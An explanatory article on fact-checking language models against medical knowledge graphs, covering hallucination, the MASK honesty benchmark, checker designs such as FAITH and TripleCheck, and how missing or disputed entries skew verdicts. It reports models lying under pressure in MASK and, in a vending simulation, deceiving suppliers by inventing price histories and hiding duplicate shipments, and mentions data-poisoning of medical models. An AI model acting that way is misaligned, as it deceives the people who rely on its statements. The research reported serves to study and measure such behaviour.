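# Checking language models against curated knowledge bases when the knowledge is disputed

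## What a knowledge base can and cannot show about a model's honesty

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A knowledge base is a maintained store of statements that its curators treat as facts. Since models often get things wrong, an obvious remedy is to compare a model's statement with the matching entry in a knowledge base and flag the statement as probably false if they conflict. Medicine is a natural place to try this because it has large stores of recorded facts and the stakes are high. But new trials overturn accepted medical facts and competent bodies disagree, so the check sometimes flags a statement that is true, or one that nobody can yet call true or false.

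A flag is a sign of error, but showing that the model was dishonest takes much more evidence than a knowledge base holds.

### Why models state falsehoods

Developers first train a model to predict what people wrote in an enormous body of text. This rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. The plausible continuation is usually right if the text mentions a fact thousands of times. If the fact appears once or never, the model still produces a plausible detail, such as a date or a dose. Researchers call such output hallucination. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test that compares models' answers with stored facts, allows for the difference by estimating how well known each subject is, from counts such as page views, and giving more credit for the obscure ones.

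*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because developers tune them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses, and no chance if it declines to answer.

Current models still guess when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a test report from an independent firm, puts the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, at 59%. The rate is the share of guesses among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 24 wrongly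 and declined to answer 16. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second among all models for the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess at many of the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some questions and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong, so even a professionally run answer key had mistakes.

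### What a checker compares

Many knowledge bases are knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a link between named things. Each link is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (aspirin, may treat, headache). A checker is a program that compares a model's statements with a knowledge base and gives each a verdict. If a model writes that aspirin does nothing for a headache, the checker can find that triple and flag the statement as conflicting with it. Real checkers need several steps to get from a paragraph of prose to a triple.

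A plain triple has no place for a dose, a date, an exception or a degree of doubt. The triple above, for example, leaves out that doctors advise against giving aspirin to children with a viral illness, because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous condition.

A curator, which may be a government agency, a company or a crowd of volunteers, decides what to add to the knowledge base, change or remove. The checker's ground truth is the resulting set of statements, which it treats as correct whether or not they are. Coverage is the share of a field's true statements that the knowledge base contains. An entry is stale if experts accepted it when a curator wrote it but have since overturned or revised it. An entry is disputed if competent people or institutions currently reject or qualify it.

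To judge how good a checker is, suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and the checker sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound statements | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All statements | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false (or harmful, if the aim is to catch harm), here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of false or harmful statements that the checker flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound statements that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

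Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, more than a third of the flags in the table are wrong, because sound statements outnumber false ones nine to one. The share of wrong flags grows as models improve. If only 20 statements in 1,000 were false and the checker kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 16 false statements and 49 sound ones, for a precision of about 25%.

These calculations also assume that somebody knows which statements are false, but the person counting often relies on the same ground truth as the checker. If 10 of the 80 "correct" flags were wrong because they relied on outdated entries, true precision would be 56%, but the developer would still report 64%.

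### Honesty and accuracy

A model's statements are accurate when they are true, and honest when they match what the model itself represents as true. A knowledge base can test only their accuracy, and only to the extent that its entries are correct.

Owain Evans and colleagues drew this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet. They favoured a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that a system's makers could feasibly have prevented. This standard is easier to apply than one against lying. To prove a lie, an assessor has to establish what the system took to be true, whereas an assessor looking for negligent falsehoods can work from the statement and the available evidence. But the standard depends more on institutions that rule on what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn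 that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead measures honesty directly, using 1,500 examples. Each starts from a simple proposition with a known answer, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers give the model a pressure prompt, which puts it in a situation where a falsehood would serve some other goal, such as writing a press statement for an employer with something to hide. They also ask about the proposition neutrally three times and, if it is a yes-or-no proposition, add two indirect questions. If the answers to these neutral questions are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition. Another language model identifies which answer each reply commits to. When the answer under pressure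 differs from the neutral one, the reply under pressure counts as a lie.

The honesty score doesn't use the ground truth. A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure is inaccurate but honest. People disagree about whether programs have beliefs, but the test only requires "belief" to mean a stable answer given without pressure. The labels are also fairly reliable. On a sample of 150 examples, hand labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. When the testers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

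In the results, more accurate models were not generally more honest. Grok 2 had the right answer on 72.5% of the examples and lied on 63%. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, had the right answer on only 33.6% and lied on 21.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most often explicitly honest, at 47.6%, and still lied on 26.6%; the remainder were evasions or cases without a clear belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation calls for some caution because small models more often lack a stable belief, which the score cannot count as a lie, and the correlation weakens when those cases are excluded. In a post accompanying *The MASK Benchmark*, the team makes only the weaker claim that honesty does not improve with scale.

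Some later models score far better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, gives scores from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 in its "thinking" mode scores 95%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 45%. The score is the share of replies that were not lies, so it also counts evasions and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35% of replies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote. The adjustment was meant to make the model more honest, not to supply it with facts, which fits the view that honesty and knowledge are separate properties.

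These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a lie. A critic pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI's own documentation gave its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well over the company's stated limit of 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.9% for a newer model, but on a version of the test that does not count a reply as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Because the models and the grading both differ, the two figures cannot show how much of the drop is due to each.

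*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports that MASK checks only one proposition per scenario, although models often lie about something else in the same reply. When a language model read the full transcripts, it frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. This has little effect on a ranking of models, since real differences between them should still be apparent, but it makes the verdict on any single reply less reliable. That is a problem for a checker, which judges single statements.

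### From a conflict to a charge of dishonesty

A flagged statement conflicts with the knowledge base, but it may still be true, and even if it is false, the model may not have been dishonest.

A knowledge base can show that a model's answer is false, but not that it is dishonest. According to Anthropic, the knowledge of its model Claude Opus 5 ends in May 2026. Suppose that a regulator withdraws a drug that September, and in December a user asks the model, which has no access to a search engine, whether the drug is still on sale. The model says yes. A checker with an up-to-date knowledge base would correctly flag the answer as false, but it is an honest error, since the model would give the same answer under any kind of questioning. One could fault the model for carelessness in not mentioning the age of its information, but not for dishonesty. To show dishonesty, someone would have to find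 out what the model answers when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, as the MASK testers do, and a knowledge base doesn't contain that information.

A model's claim can conflict with a knowledge base and still be true, because the entry may be wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until the age of three. In 2015 LEAP, a British trial of 640 high-risk infants, found that by the age of five about 17% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic to them, against about 3% of those who had eaten them regularly. If a knowledge base still contained (avoiding peanuts in infancy, prevents, peanut allergy), a check against it would flag a model that sincerely and correctly said that early peanut foods lower the risk for such infants.

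A model can also deceive without contradicting any entry, so finding no contradictions does not show that it is honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which models run a vending machine business for a year. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. No medical or general knowledge base would hold a simulated supplier's past prices, so a checker would have had nothing to compare these statements with.

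### Four ways in which knowledge is contested

The peanut example is easy because almost everyone now agrees about who was right. Often people still disagree, and MASK doesn't help in those cases because Ren and colleagues excluded propositions whose truth is subjective or widely debated. They also excluded prompts that present supposed new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its answer in response. These exclusions were sensible in a test of lying, but they remove the cases in which a knowledge base is least reliable. There are four kinds of such cases, and a verdict of "false" goes wrong in a different way in each.

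An entry may be out of date, like the one on peanuts. In that case a right answer exists, and a curator who notices the problem can update the entry.

The evidence for a claim may be unsettled. Researchers who pooled trials of vitamin D supplements in 2021 found a small protective effect against respiratory infections, but when they added newer trials in 2025, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Neither "vitamin D prevents respiratory infections" nor "vitamin D does not prevent respiratory infections" is established well enough to use as ground truth. A checker that uses either one will flag reasonable statements that support the other, so replacing one entry with the other doesn't fix the problem.

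Institutions may disagree, as they do on breast cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40 to 74. The National Health Service in England invites women every three years, from about 50 until they turn 71. An entry for either policy is accurate as a record of what that body advises, but it becomes misleading if a curator leaves out the body's name. If the knowledge base contains only the American entry, a checker could flag a model that correctly tells a woman in Leeds when to expect her first invitation.

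A statement may also mix fact with a value judgement, as in "Isotretinoin is too dangerous to prescribe for moderate acne." A checker can confirm that the drug can cause severe birth defects, but how much risk clearer skin is worth depends on the patient and what she cares about. A checker that marks the whole sentence "false" presents someone's weighing of risks as a fact.

Real disputes tend to combine several of these. Screening bodies, for example, differ partly over the evidence and partly over how many false alarms they will accept for each cancer caught early. In any of the four cases, a statement that contradicts the entry may be a mistake, or it may be legitimate dissent, meaning good-faith disagreement with an accepted position, supported by evidence or argument that others can examine. A checker that detects only the contradiction, and not the reasons behind the statement, will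 flag both in the same way.

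## How a checker turns an answer into a verdict

Graph-based checkers usually take five stages to turn an answer into a verdict on each of its claims. They extract claims from the answer, match the terms in each claim to entries in the knowledge graph, look for a link between those entries, score the link, and act on the score. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so a checker can flag a claim because it misread a sentence or mismatched a term, as well as because the claim is false.

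Two medical systems illustrate the stages. Alber, Yang and colleagues built a checker that sorts claims into true and false, and tested it on text from language models whose training data contained planted falsehoods (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Zhou, Huang and colleagues built FAITH, which gives each claim a score between −1 and 1 (*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, 2025). The sentence "Aspirin relieves headaches but does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" can serve as an example for both. It is true, because a hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse.

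### Extracting claims

The checker converts the answer into a list of triples. The example should yield (aspirin, relieves, headache) and (aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke).

Both systems use a language model to turn text into triples. Alber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write triples only for relationships that the text states explicitly, to leave out vague terms such as "a medication", and to prefer a few reliable triples to many doubtful ones. This caution can leave some claims unchecked, because the system checks only triples. FAITH uses GPT-4o, which first lists the medical terms in the answer and then works out how they relate, guided by five examples that clinicians wrote. It goes over the text several times to catch omissions, and a further prompt has it reread its triples for any it made up. When Zhou and colleagues tested these prompts separately, the repeated passes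 mainly found more of the claims in the answer, while the rereading kept out made-up ones.

Extraction typically fails by losing a condition. *MedScore (2025)*, a method for checking free-form medical answers, calls a claim "incomplete" if the extractor has split a sentence so finely that a condition or modifier drops out and the meaning changes. Suppose a model writes that ibuprofen is safe for most adults who have no kidney disease. An extractor that returns (ibuprofen, is safe for, adults) has dropped both "most" and the kidney condition, so the checker will judge a broader claim than the model made.

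An extractor can sometimes keep the condition by putting it in the object. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document that calls paracetamol safe in recommended doses and a claim that it is safe in any amount. The system turns both texts into triples, which makes the conflict between "recommended doses" and "any amount" visible. But GraphCheck compares a claim with a document that the user supplies. A curated medical graph is unlikely to have an entry for "any amount", so a checker that used one would lose the conflict at the next stage. Even with a document to compare against, GraphCheck did less well on two collections where claims averaged more than 50 words, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the detail was lost when the text was turned into triples.

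Newer extractors can write more than a bare triple. *TriQua* (2026), for instance, lets a language model add context, cause, sequence or provenance when the basic fact would be unclear without it. This preserves the claim's meaning, but it improves the verdict only if the knowledge base records the same sort of detail.

### Matching terms to entries

Next, the checker finds the knowledge base entries that the terms in each triple refer to. Doctors have many names for the same thing, and British and American spellings differ, so a search for identical strings would miss many matches.

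Alber and colleagues used BIOS, a graph that its developers compiled by running software over the abstracts and articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The full graph has millions of concepts. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. Without synonyms, a checker needs another way to recognize that "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" are the same disease, so they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The embeddings came from MedCPT, a small language model trained on records of which articles people clicked on after searching PubMed. If "lung cancer" has no entry, the checker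 picks the entry with the closest embedding.

FAITH looks terms up in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a thesaurus maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. The UMLS links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies and gives each concept an identifier, so "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same entry. When FAITH finds no identifier for a term, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

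A search for the closest embedding always returns something, even if the graph has no entry for the term. Designers can guard against this by requiring a minimum similarity. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines spelling, embeddings and synonym lists into one matching score and treats anything under 0.5 as unmatched when it uses BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies.

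Embeddings have a more dangerous weakness with negation. "Treats" and "does not treat" appear in similar contexts, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that models trained on context are therefore insensitive to negation and opposites. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one widely used type of embedding model gave a sentence a similarity of 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. A checker that relied on this model alone would match a denial to the statement it denies.

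Small differences in meaning also cause errors. Alber and colleagues found that inexact matches let some harmful claims through, so they changed the program to discard near matches whenever an exact one was available. Recall on single triples rose from 0.740 to 0.812, while precision fell from 0.824 to 0.796.

### Looking up a fact or searching for a path

Once the checker has two entries and a relation, it looks at how the graph connects the entries. Alber and colleagues use a plain look-up, which marks a claim true if its triple is in the graph and false otherwise.

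For the first half of the example, the program matches (aspirin, relieves, headache) to (aspirin, may treat, headache), finds that triple in the graph and returns "true". The second half needs an extra step, because medical graphs contain almost no negative facts. They record what a drug treats and seldom what it doesn't. Early versions of the program tended to match negative claims to their positive counterparts, as the embedding results above would lead one to expect. Alber and colleagues therefore used spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to detect negation in the relation, and reversed the verdict when they found it. It works as follows:

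1. GPT-4 extracts (aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke).
2. The program matches this to (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke).
3. It finds no such triple in the graph, so the provisional verdict is "false".
4. spaCy detects the "not", and the program changes the verdict to "true".

The final answer is correct, but only because the relation missing from the graph is false. If the relation were true and the graph had omitted it, the same steps would approve the denial of a real treatment and reject a correct claim that the treatment works. Handling negation raised precision on single triples only modestly, from 0.797 to 0.824, and recall fell slightly, from 0.746 to 0.740.

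Alber and colleagues also tried a list of relations that should exclude one another. Under these rules, a drug that "may treat" a condition cannot also cause it or be contraindicated in it. The rules are reasonable but have exceptions. Painkillers, for example, treat headaches but also cause them if people take them too often. The list hardly changed the results, and they left it out of the final version because someone would have to write such rules by hand for every relation in a larger graph.

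FAITH searches more widely. Its graph, the 2025AA release of UMLS, has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. (Alber and colleagues had rejected UMLS for their own checker because they found too few relationships in it other than synonymy.) If no single link joins the two concepts in a claim, FAITH looks for a chain of links. There are too many possible chains to examine them all, so it takes the shortest, on the theory that the most direct connection is the most informative.

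Searching for paths lets FAITH evaluate claims that the graph doesn't contain word for word. But almost any two medical concepts are a few links apart, especially if the path passes through a general concept such as "pain" or "disease". Finding a path is therefore weak evidence for a claim, and the verdict depends almost entirely on how the checker scores the path.

### Scoring a path

Zhou and colleagues score each claim with this formula, in which the sum runs over the intermediate entities on the path, from i = 2 to i = k − 1:

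W(p, t) = S(p, t) ÷ [ Σ ( e^(α · PR(eᵢ)) ÷ u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) ) + 1 ÷ u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W(p, t) | the score of the claim |
| t | the claim, a triple such as (aspirin, relieves, headache) |
| r̂ | the relation in the claim, here "relieves" |
| p | the shortest path, made up of k entities (e₁ to eₖ) and the k − 1 relations between them (r₁ to rₖ₋₁) |
| S(p, t) | the average cosine similarity between r̂ and the relations on the path |
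| PR(eᵢ) | the PageRank of an intermediate entity, a measure of how central it is in the graph |
| α | a constant, set to 100 |
| u(rᵢ, r̂) | how strongly a relation on the path and the relation in the claim tend to occur together in the graph |

S measures whether the path is about the same kind of relationship as the claim. The expression in square brackets is a penalty. Every extra step adds to it, and a step adds more if it passes through a very general entity or uses a relation that has little to do with the one in the claim. Dividing by the penalty lowers the score.

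The first example is (aspirin, relieves, headache), with a graph that contains the direct link "may treat". There are only two entities, so the sum has no terms and the formula reduces to S × u. If the similarity between "relieves" and "may treat" is 0.9 and their co-occurrence is 0.8, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The values in this and the following examples are invented.

Suppose the claim is (aspirin, relieves, migraine), and the shortest path links aspirin to headache by "may treat" and headache to migraine by "symptom of".

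- The similarities to "relieves" are 0.9 for "may treat" and 0.3 for "symptom of", so S is their average, 0.6.
- Headache has a PageRank of 0.002, so e^(100 × 0.002) is about 1.22. Dividing by a co-occurrence of 0.8 gives 1.53.
- The last step has a co-occurrence of 0.4, and 1 ÷ 0.4 is 2.5.
- The score is 0.6 ÷ (1.53 + 2.5), or about 0.15.

The indirect claim scores about a fifth as much as the direct one. If the path ran through a more general concept with a PageRank of 0.01, the score would fall further, to about 0.10. The penalty for generality should affect few paths, because only the largest hubs have a PageRank high enough to matter. PageRank values normally add up to 1 across a graph, so the average concept among 3.4 million has a value of about 0.0000003, which makes the exponential almost exactly 1.

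FAITH then averages the scores of all the claims in an answer, which can hide a serious mistake. If nine claims score 0.7 and a dangerous one scores −0.5, the answer still scores 0.58. Repetition also distorts the average, because a claim that the extractor lists twice counts twice, a problem that *MedScore* also points out. The individual claim scores are more useful than the overall score for finding errors.

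The sign of the score is a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues interpret negative values as contradictions. But when u is positive, the score is negative only if S is, which requires the embeddings of the relations to point in broadly opposite directions. The work on negation shows that opposites often have quite similar embeddings. Suppose a model writes that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke and the graph records that the drug is contraindicated. If the similarity between "treats" and "contraindicated in" is 0.6 and their co-occurrence is 0.2, the claim scores 0.12, which is positive and close to the 0.15 for migraine. FAITH would then treat a claim that the graph contradicts much like one that the graph weakly supports. Zhou and colleagues chose S because "indication" and "contraindication" mean different things, but S reflects that difference only if the embedding model separates the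 two relations well.

### Letting a language model judge

Instead of using a formula, a checker can give the claim and the relevant triples to a language model and ask for a verdict. A language model should handle negation and phrasing better than a formula. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) provides some support for this, using claims about general knowledge and a graph drawn from Wikipedia. A classifier that used only features such as the number of links, the entities present and the types of relation was right on 66.5% of all claims and 41.1% of those with a negation. BERT, an early language model that received the triples as text, was right on 92.7% of all claims and 91.7% of those with a negation.

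But a language model has memorised many facts, and may judge from memory while appearing to use the evidence. To separate the effect of the evidence from that of memory, Upadhyay and colleagues gave the same 300 claims to two small OpenAI models with and without the triples. The triples raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini from 71.7% to 84.3% and that of GPT-4.1-mini from 74.7% to 84.0%. So the evidence does change the verdicts, mostly for the better. With GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 49 wrong answers and made 21 right ones wrong, but that model's accuracy did not change on claims that required several links.

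Given the triples, GPT-4.1-mini made most of its mistakes (about 37 of 48) by rejecting claims that the graph supported. It was right on 93.8% of refuted claims but only 69.9% of supported ones. This is a problem if the checker is meant to avoid flagging sound statements. Every verdict cited particular triples, about six on average, and Upadhyay and colleagues at one point take this as confirmation that the model was using the evidence. In their discussion of limitations, they concede that a citation doesn't show that the cited triple supports the verdict, which seems the safer reading.

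Errors can also arise after the judge has understood the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims through a checker that reads text passages instead of a graph. In a setting where the evidence was easy to find, the checker wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled. In 33 of these cases, the judge had complete evidence, so a better search would not have helped. The judge declined to decide in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict that automatic validation rules overturned. One rule accepts "supported" only if the judge has also marked some passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of at least 0.6. In one case, the judge correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day in its written reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules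 detected the mismatch and replaced the verdict with "not enough information", so the final answer was still wrong.

A designer can also combine a language model with a graph. MedRAGChecker first uses a language model to estimate whether retrieved medical texts support a claim. It then uses the graph only if the model's probability of support is above 70% and the graph's score for the claim is below 0.3. Ji and colleagues added this restriction because a graph with gaps produced false contradictions when they applied it to every claim. They illustrate the method with the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved texts don't mention Reye's syndrome, so the language model gives the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph gives it 0.05. The combined value is 0.18, and the checker rejects the claim. The graph carries about three quarters of the weight in this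 example, so the conditions for using it matter a great deal. About 12% of the claims that the program could link to the graph met them. When the graph changed the verdict, the combined system agreed with human judges 69.8% of the time, against 63.4% for the language model alone.

The designer also decides how the judge handles uncertainty. For comparison with their own program, Alber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge triples from memory and told it to answer "false" for anything "subject to ongoing research and debate". That makes some sense in a filter against harm, but a "false" from this judge could mean that a claim is wrong, that it is disputed or that GPT-4 had no information about it, and nobody who sees only the verdict can tell which.

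### How often the verdicts were right

Alber and colleagues' checker had a precision of 0.803 and a recall of 0.919 on whole passages. Its F1 score, which combines the two (twice their product divided by their sum), was 0.857.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test passages appear to have been harmful. The checker's accuracy, the share of all passages it classified correctly, was 0.781, and the three figures are consistent only if about 71% of the passages were harmful. On that test set, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.71, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.83. The checker's F1 score was only slightly higher, and the figures also imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Most answers from a normal model are harmless, so the checker's precision in ordinary use would be far lower than 0.803.

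Further tests indicate that most of the program's errors come from matching real medical statements, in their own words, to the graph's limited set of entries. For single triples, the F1 score was 0.805 with GPT-4 as the extractor and 0.833 with manual extraction. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, but even a perfect extractor would probably gain only a few points. The score rose to 0.993 when the team skipped prose, took true triples straight from the graph, and made false ones by scrambling them into combinations that the graph did not contain. The program is therefore almost perfect at telling whether a triple is in the graph.

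To test FAITH, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 UK clinicians with at least five years of practice. Each graded five answers to medical questions on factuality, relevance and potential harm, and gave an overall mark. The answers came from GPT-4o, from Llama 3.1 (a smaller and weaker model) or from the official answer key, and at least two clinicians graded each one. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. BLEU-4, an older measure that counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, had a correlation of 0.081.

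With a correlation of 0.696, the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the clinicians' judgements. The sample was also small, with at most 48 answers from 16 questions and three possible sources. The clinicians consistently ranked the official answers first, GPT-4o second and Llama 3.1 third, so part of the correlation may reflect FAITH's ability to tell good sources from bad ones. This ability is useful for comparing models, and FAITH did separate all five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, but it is less relevant to a checker that must decide whether a particular sentence is wrong.

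For that purpose, the more telling test is whether FAITH found the worst error in an answer. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had scored below full marks for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.62. In 83.6% of cases, it gave the marked claim one of its five lowest scores. This helps a clinician who has time to review five claims, but how much depends on the length of the answer. If an answer had only ten claims, five picked at random would include the marked one half the time. The clinicians' choices were also an inexact standard, because people can reasonably disagree about which of several errors is worst.

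FAITH's scores were very consistent. When GPT-4o reworded each answer ten times, the scores typically varied by about 1.4% of their average. They also separated true from false claims in two collections of medical statements whose truth was already known. But if a bad entry in the knowledge base leads to a wrong verdict, a consistent checker will repeat that verdict on every rewording.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the graph matters by deleting a random 20% of its links, deleting a random 20% of its concepts together with their links, or adding 20% more links that were random and false. Deleting concepts and adding false links both made the results worse. The system's design suggests why. A claim becomes unverifiable when one of its terms has no entry, and a single false link can create a shortcut that replaces a longer but correct path. A missing link may do less damage because the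 search can often find another route. If this explanation is right, a checker like FAITH is more vulnerable to false links than to an equal number of missing ones, which is a reason for curators to be cautious about what they add.

### Acting on the verdict

The last stage uses the verdicts to determine what happens to the answer. The checker can run in the background and alert someone, or intervene before the user sees the answer. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where part of Alber's team works, presents the team's checker as a way to monitor a model's output in near-real time. FAITH's scores can also trigger a refusal or a revised answer.

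If the system acts on whole answers, small error rates add up. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and a single flag is enough to hold back an answer, an answer with ten sound claims has about a 40% chance of being held back (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the errors are independent). Requiring two or more flags would lower that chance, but it would let through an answer with one dangerous mistake.

González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) developed *TripleCheck* at the drug company Novo Nordisk for systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them. It leaves the answer unchanged, checks every triple against the retrieved documents and a large biomedical graph, and shows the user whether the triple is supported by both, by the graph only, by the documents only, or by neither. It also gives a separate warning if a document or the graph contradicts the claim.

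These labels carry more information than "true" and "false". González and colleagues treat support from the documents alone as a possible sign that the graph is incomplete or the idea is new, and a contradiction from the graph as a sign that the matter is contested. "Supported by neither" may mean that the model made the claim up, or just that neither source covers it. Checking both sources also helps with true claims that lack a citation. For example, SciFact, a standard collection of scientific claims, includes the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine. The accompanying text doesn't support this, so a text-only checker would mark it as unsupported, but it is a well-known fact and the graph contains it. About 10% of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted fell into the "graph only" category.

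TripleCheck's overall accuracy is middling. It had an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact, where four other systems that had not trained on the collection scored between 0.40 and 0.79. It is still unclear whether the labels lead people to better decisions, because only one expert has tried them, on 30 claims. This expert liked being able to accept some parts of an answer and question others, but found that too much detail could overwhelm a non-specialist. When only the graph supported a claim, the expert assumed that the claim was fine and the document search had missed something. That was correct for vitamin B12, but if the graph's entry were out of date, the same assumption would lead a user to trust it over the newer documents.

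## What happens to claims the knowledge base does not contain

No medical knowledge base contains every true statement, so a checker needs a rule for claims it cannot find. The rule matters most for new findings and minority views, because curators usually add an entry only after a claim has been accepted.

### Two readings of a missing entry

A statement absent from the knowledge base is false under the closed-world reading and unknown under the open-world reading. An airline's timetable suits the closed-world reading, because if it lists no Tuesday flight from Leeds to Lima, there isn't one. A birdwatcher's notebook suits the open-world reading, because the wood may have owls that the notebook doesn't record.

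Many knowledge bases are complete for some kinds of fact but not others. The local closed-world reading therefore treats a missing claim as false only if the curator has declared that kind of fact complete. A regulator's register of licensed drugs is complete more or less by definition, so a drug missing from it has no licence. A list of the conditions each drug can treat is never complete, because researchers keep finding new uses.

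*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of how language models handle missing facts, turns the three readings into a procedure. The program answers "true" if the statement is among the recorded facts or follows from them by rule. Otherwise, it looks for an explicit denial and answers "false" if it finds one. The choice of reading matters only if the program finds neither the statement nor a denial. The answer is then "false" under the closed reading, "unknown" under the open reading, and "false" under the local reading if the curator has declared that kind of fact complete.

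An open-world checker can therefore refute a claim only if somebody has recorded a denial. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) also concludes that these knowledge bases need explicit negative statements. Medical graphs have almost none apart from contraindications and similar entries. An open-world checker using these graphs could confirm many claims but would hardly ever refute one, and it would answer "unknown" to the claim that aspirin cures malaria. Anyone who wants a medical checker to catch falsehoods therefore has a strong reason to count a claim's absence from the graph against it, even though the graph is incomplete.

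### New findings and minority views

Alber and colleagues' look-up program applies the closed reading to every relation. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, for some people with obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Suppose a curator last updated a graph a year earlier, so it contains the drug and the disorder but no "may treat" link between them. The program would flag a model that correctly stated the new use and, because of how it handles negation, approve one that denied it. Both errors favour what doctors accepted when the graph was last updated.

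FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" only when the knowledge base lacks one of its terms, such as a drug too new to have an identifier. Zhou and colleagues call it a conservative choice to leave such claims unscored, since FAITH then scores only those for which it has a reliable basis. FAITH does score claims when only the link is missing. Tirzepatide and sleep apnoea would both have identifiers, so FAITH would look for a path between them, perhaps through obesity, and give the claim a low score. In practice, it partly follows a closed-world assumption by counting a missing link against a claim, but it does not count a missing term that way.

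Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, regard claims missing from the knowledge base as the field's most persistent semantic problem. They point out that a missing path is not evidence that a claim is false, yet people routinely interpret path scores as if it were. This matters when a system acts on the score. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o decline to answer when its response scored below a cut-off, which they varied from the bottom 5% to the bottom 50% of scores. This raised accuracy on the remaining medical exam questions. But exam questions mostly test settled knowledge, where a weak connection in the graph is a fairly good sign of error, whereas for a recent finding it may only mean that the graph is out of date.

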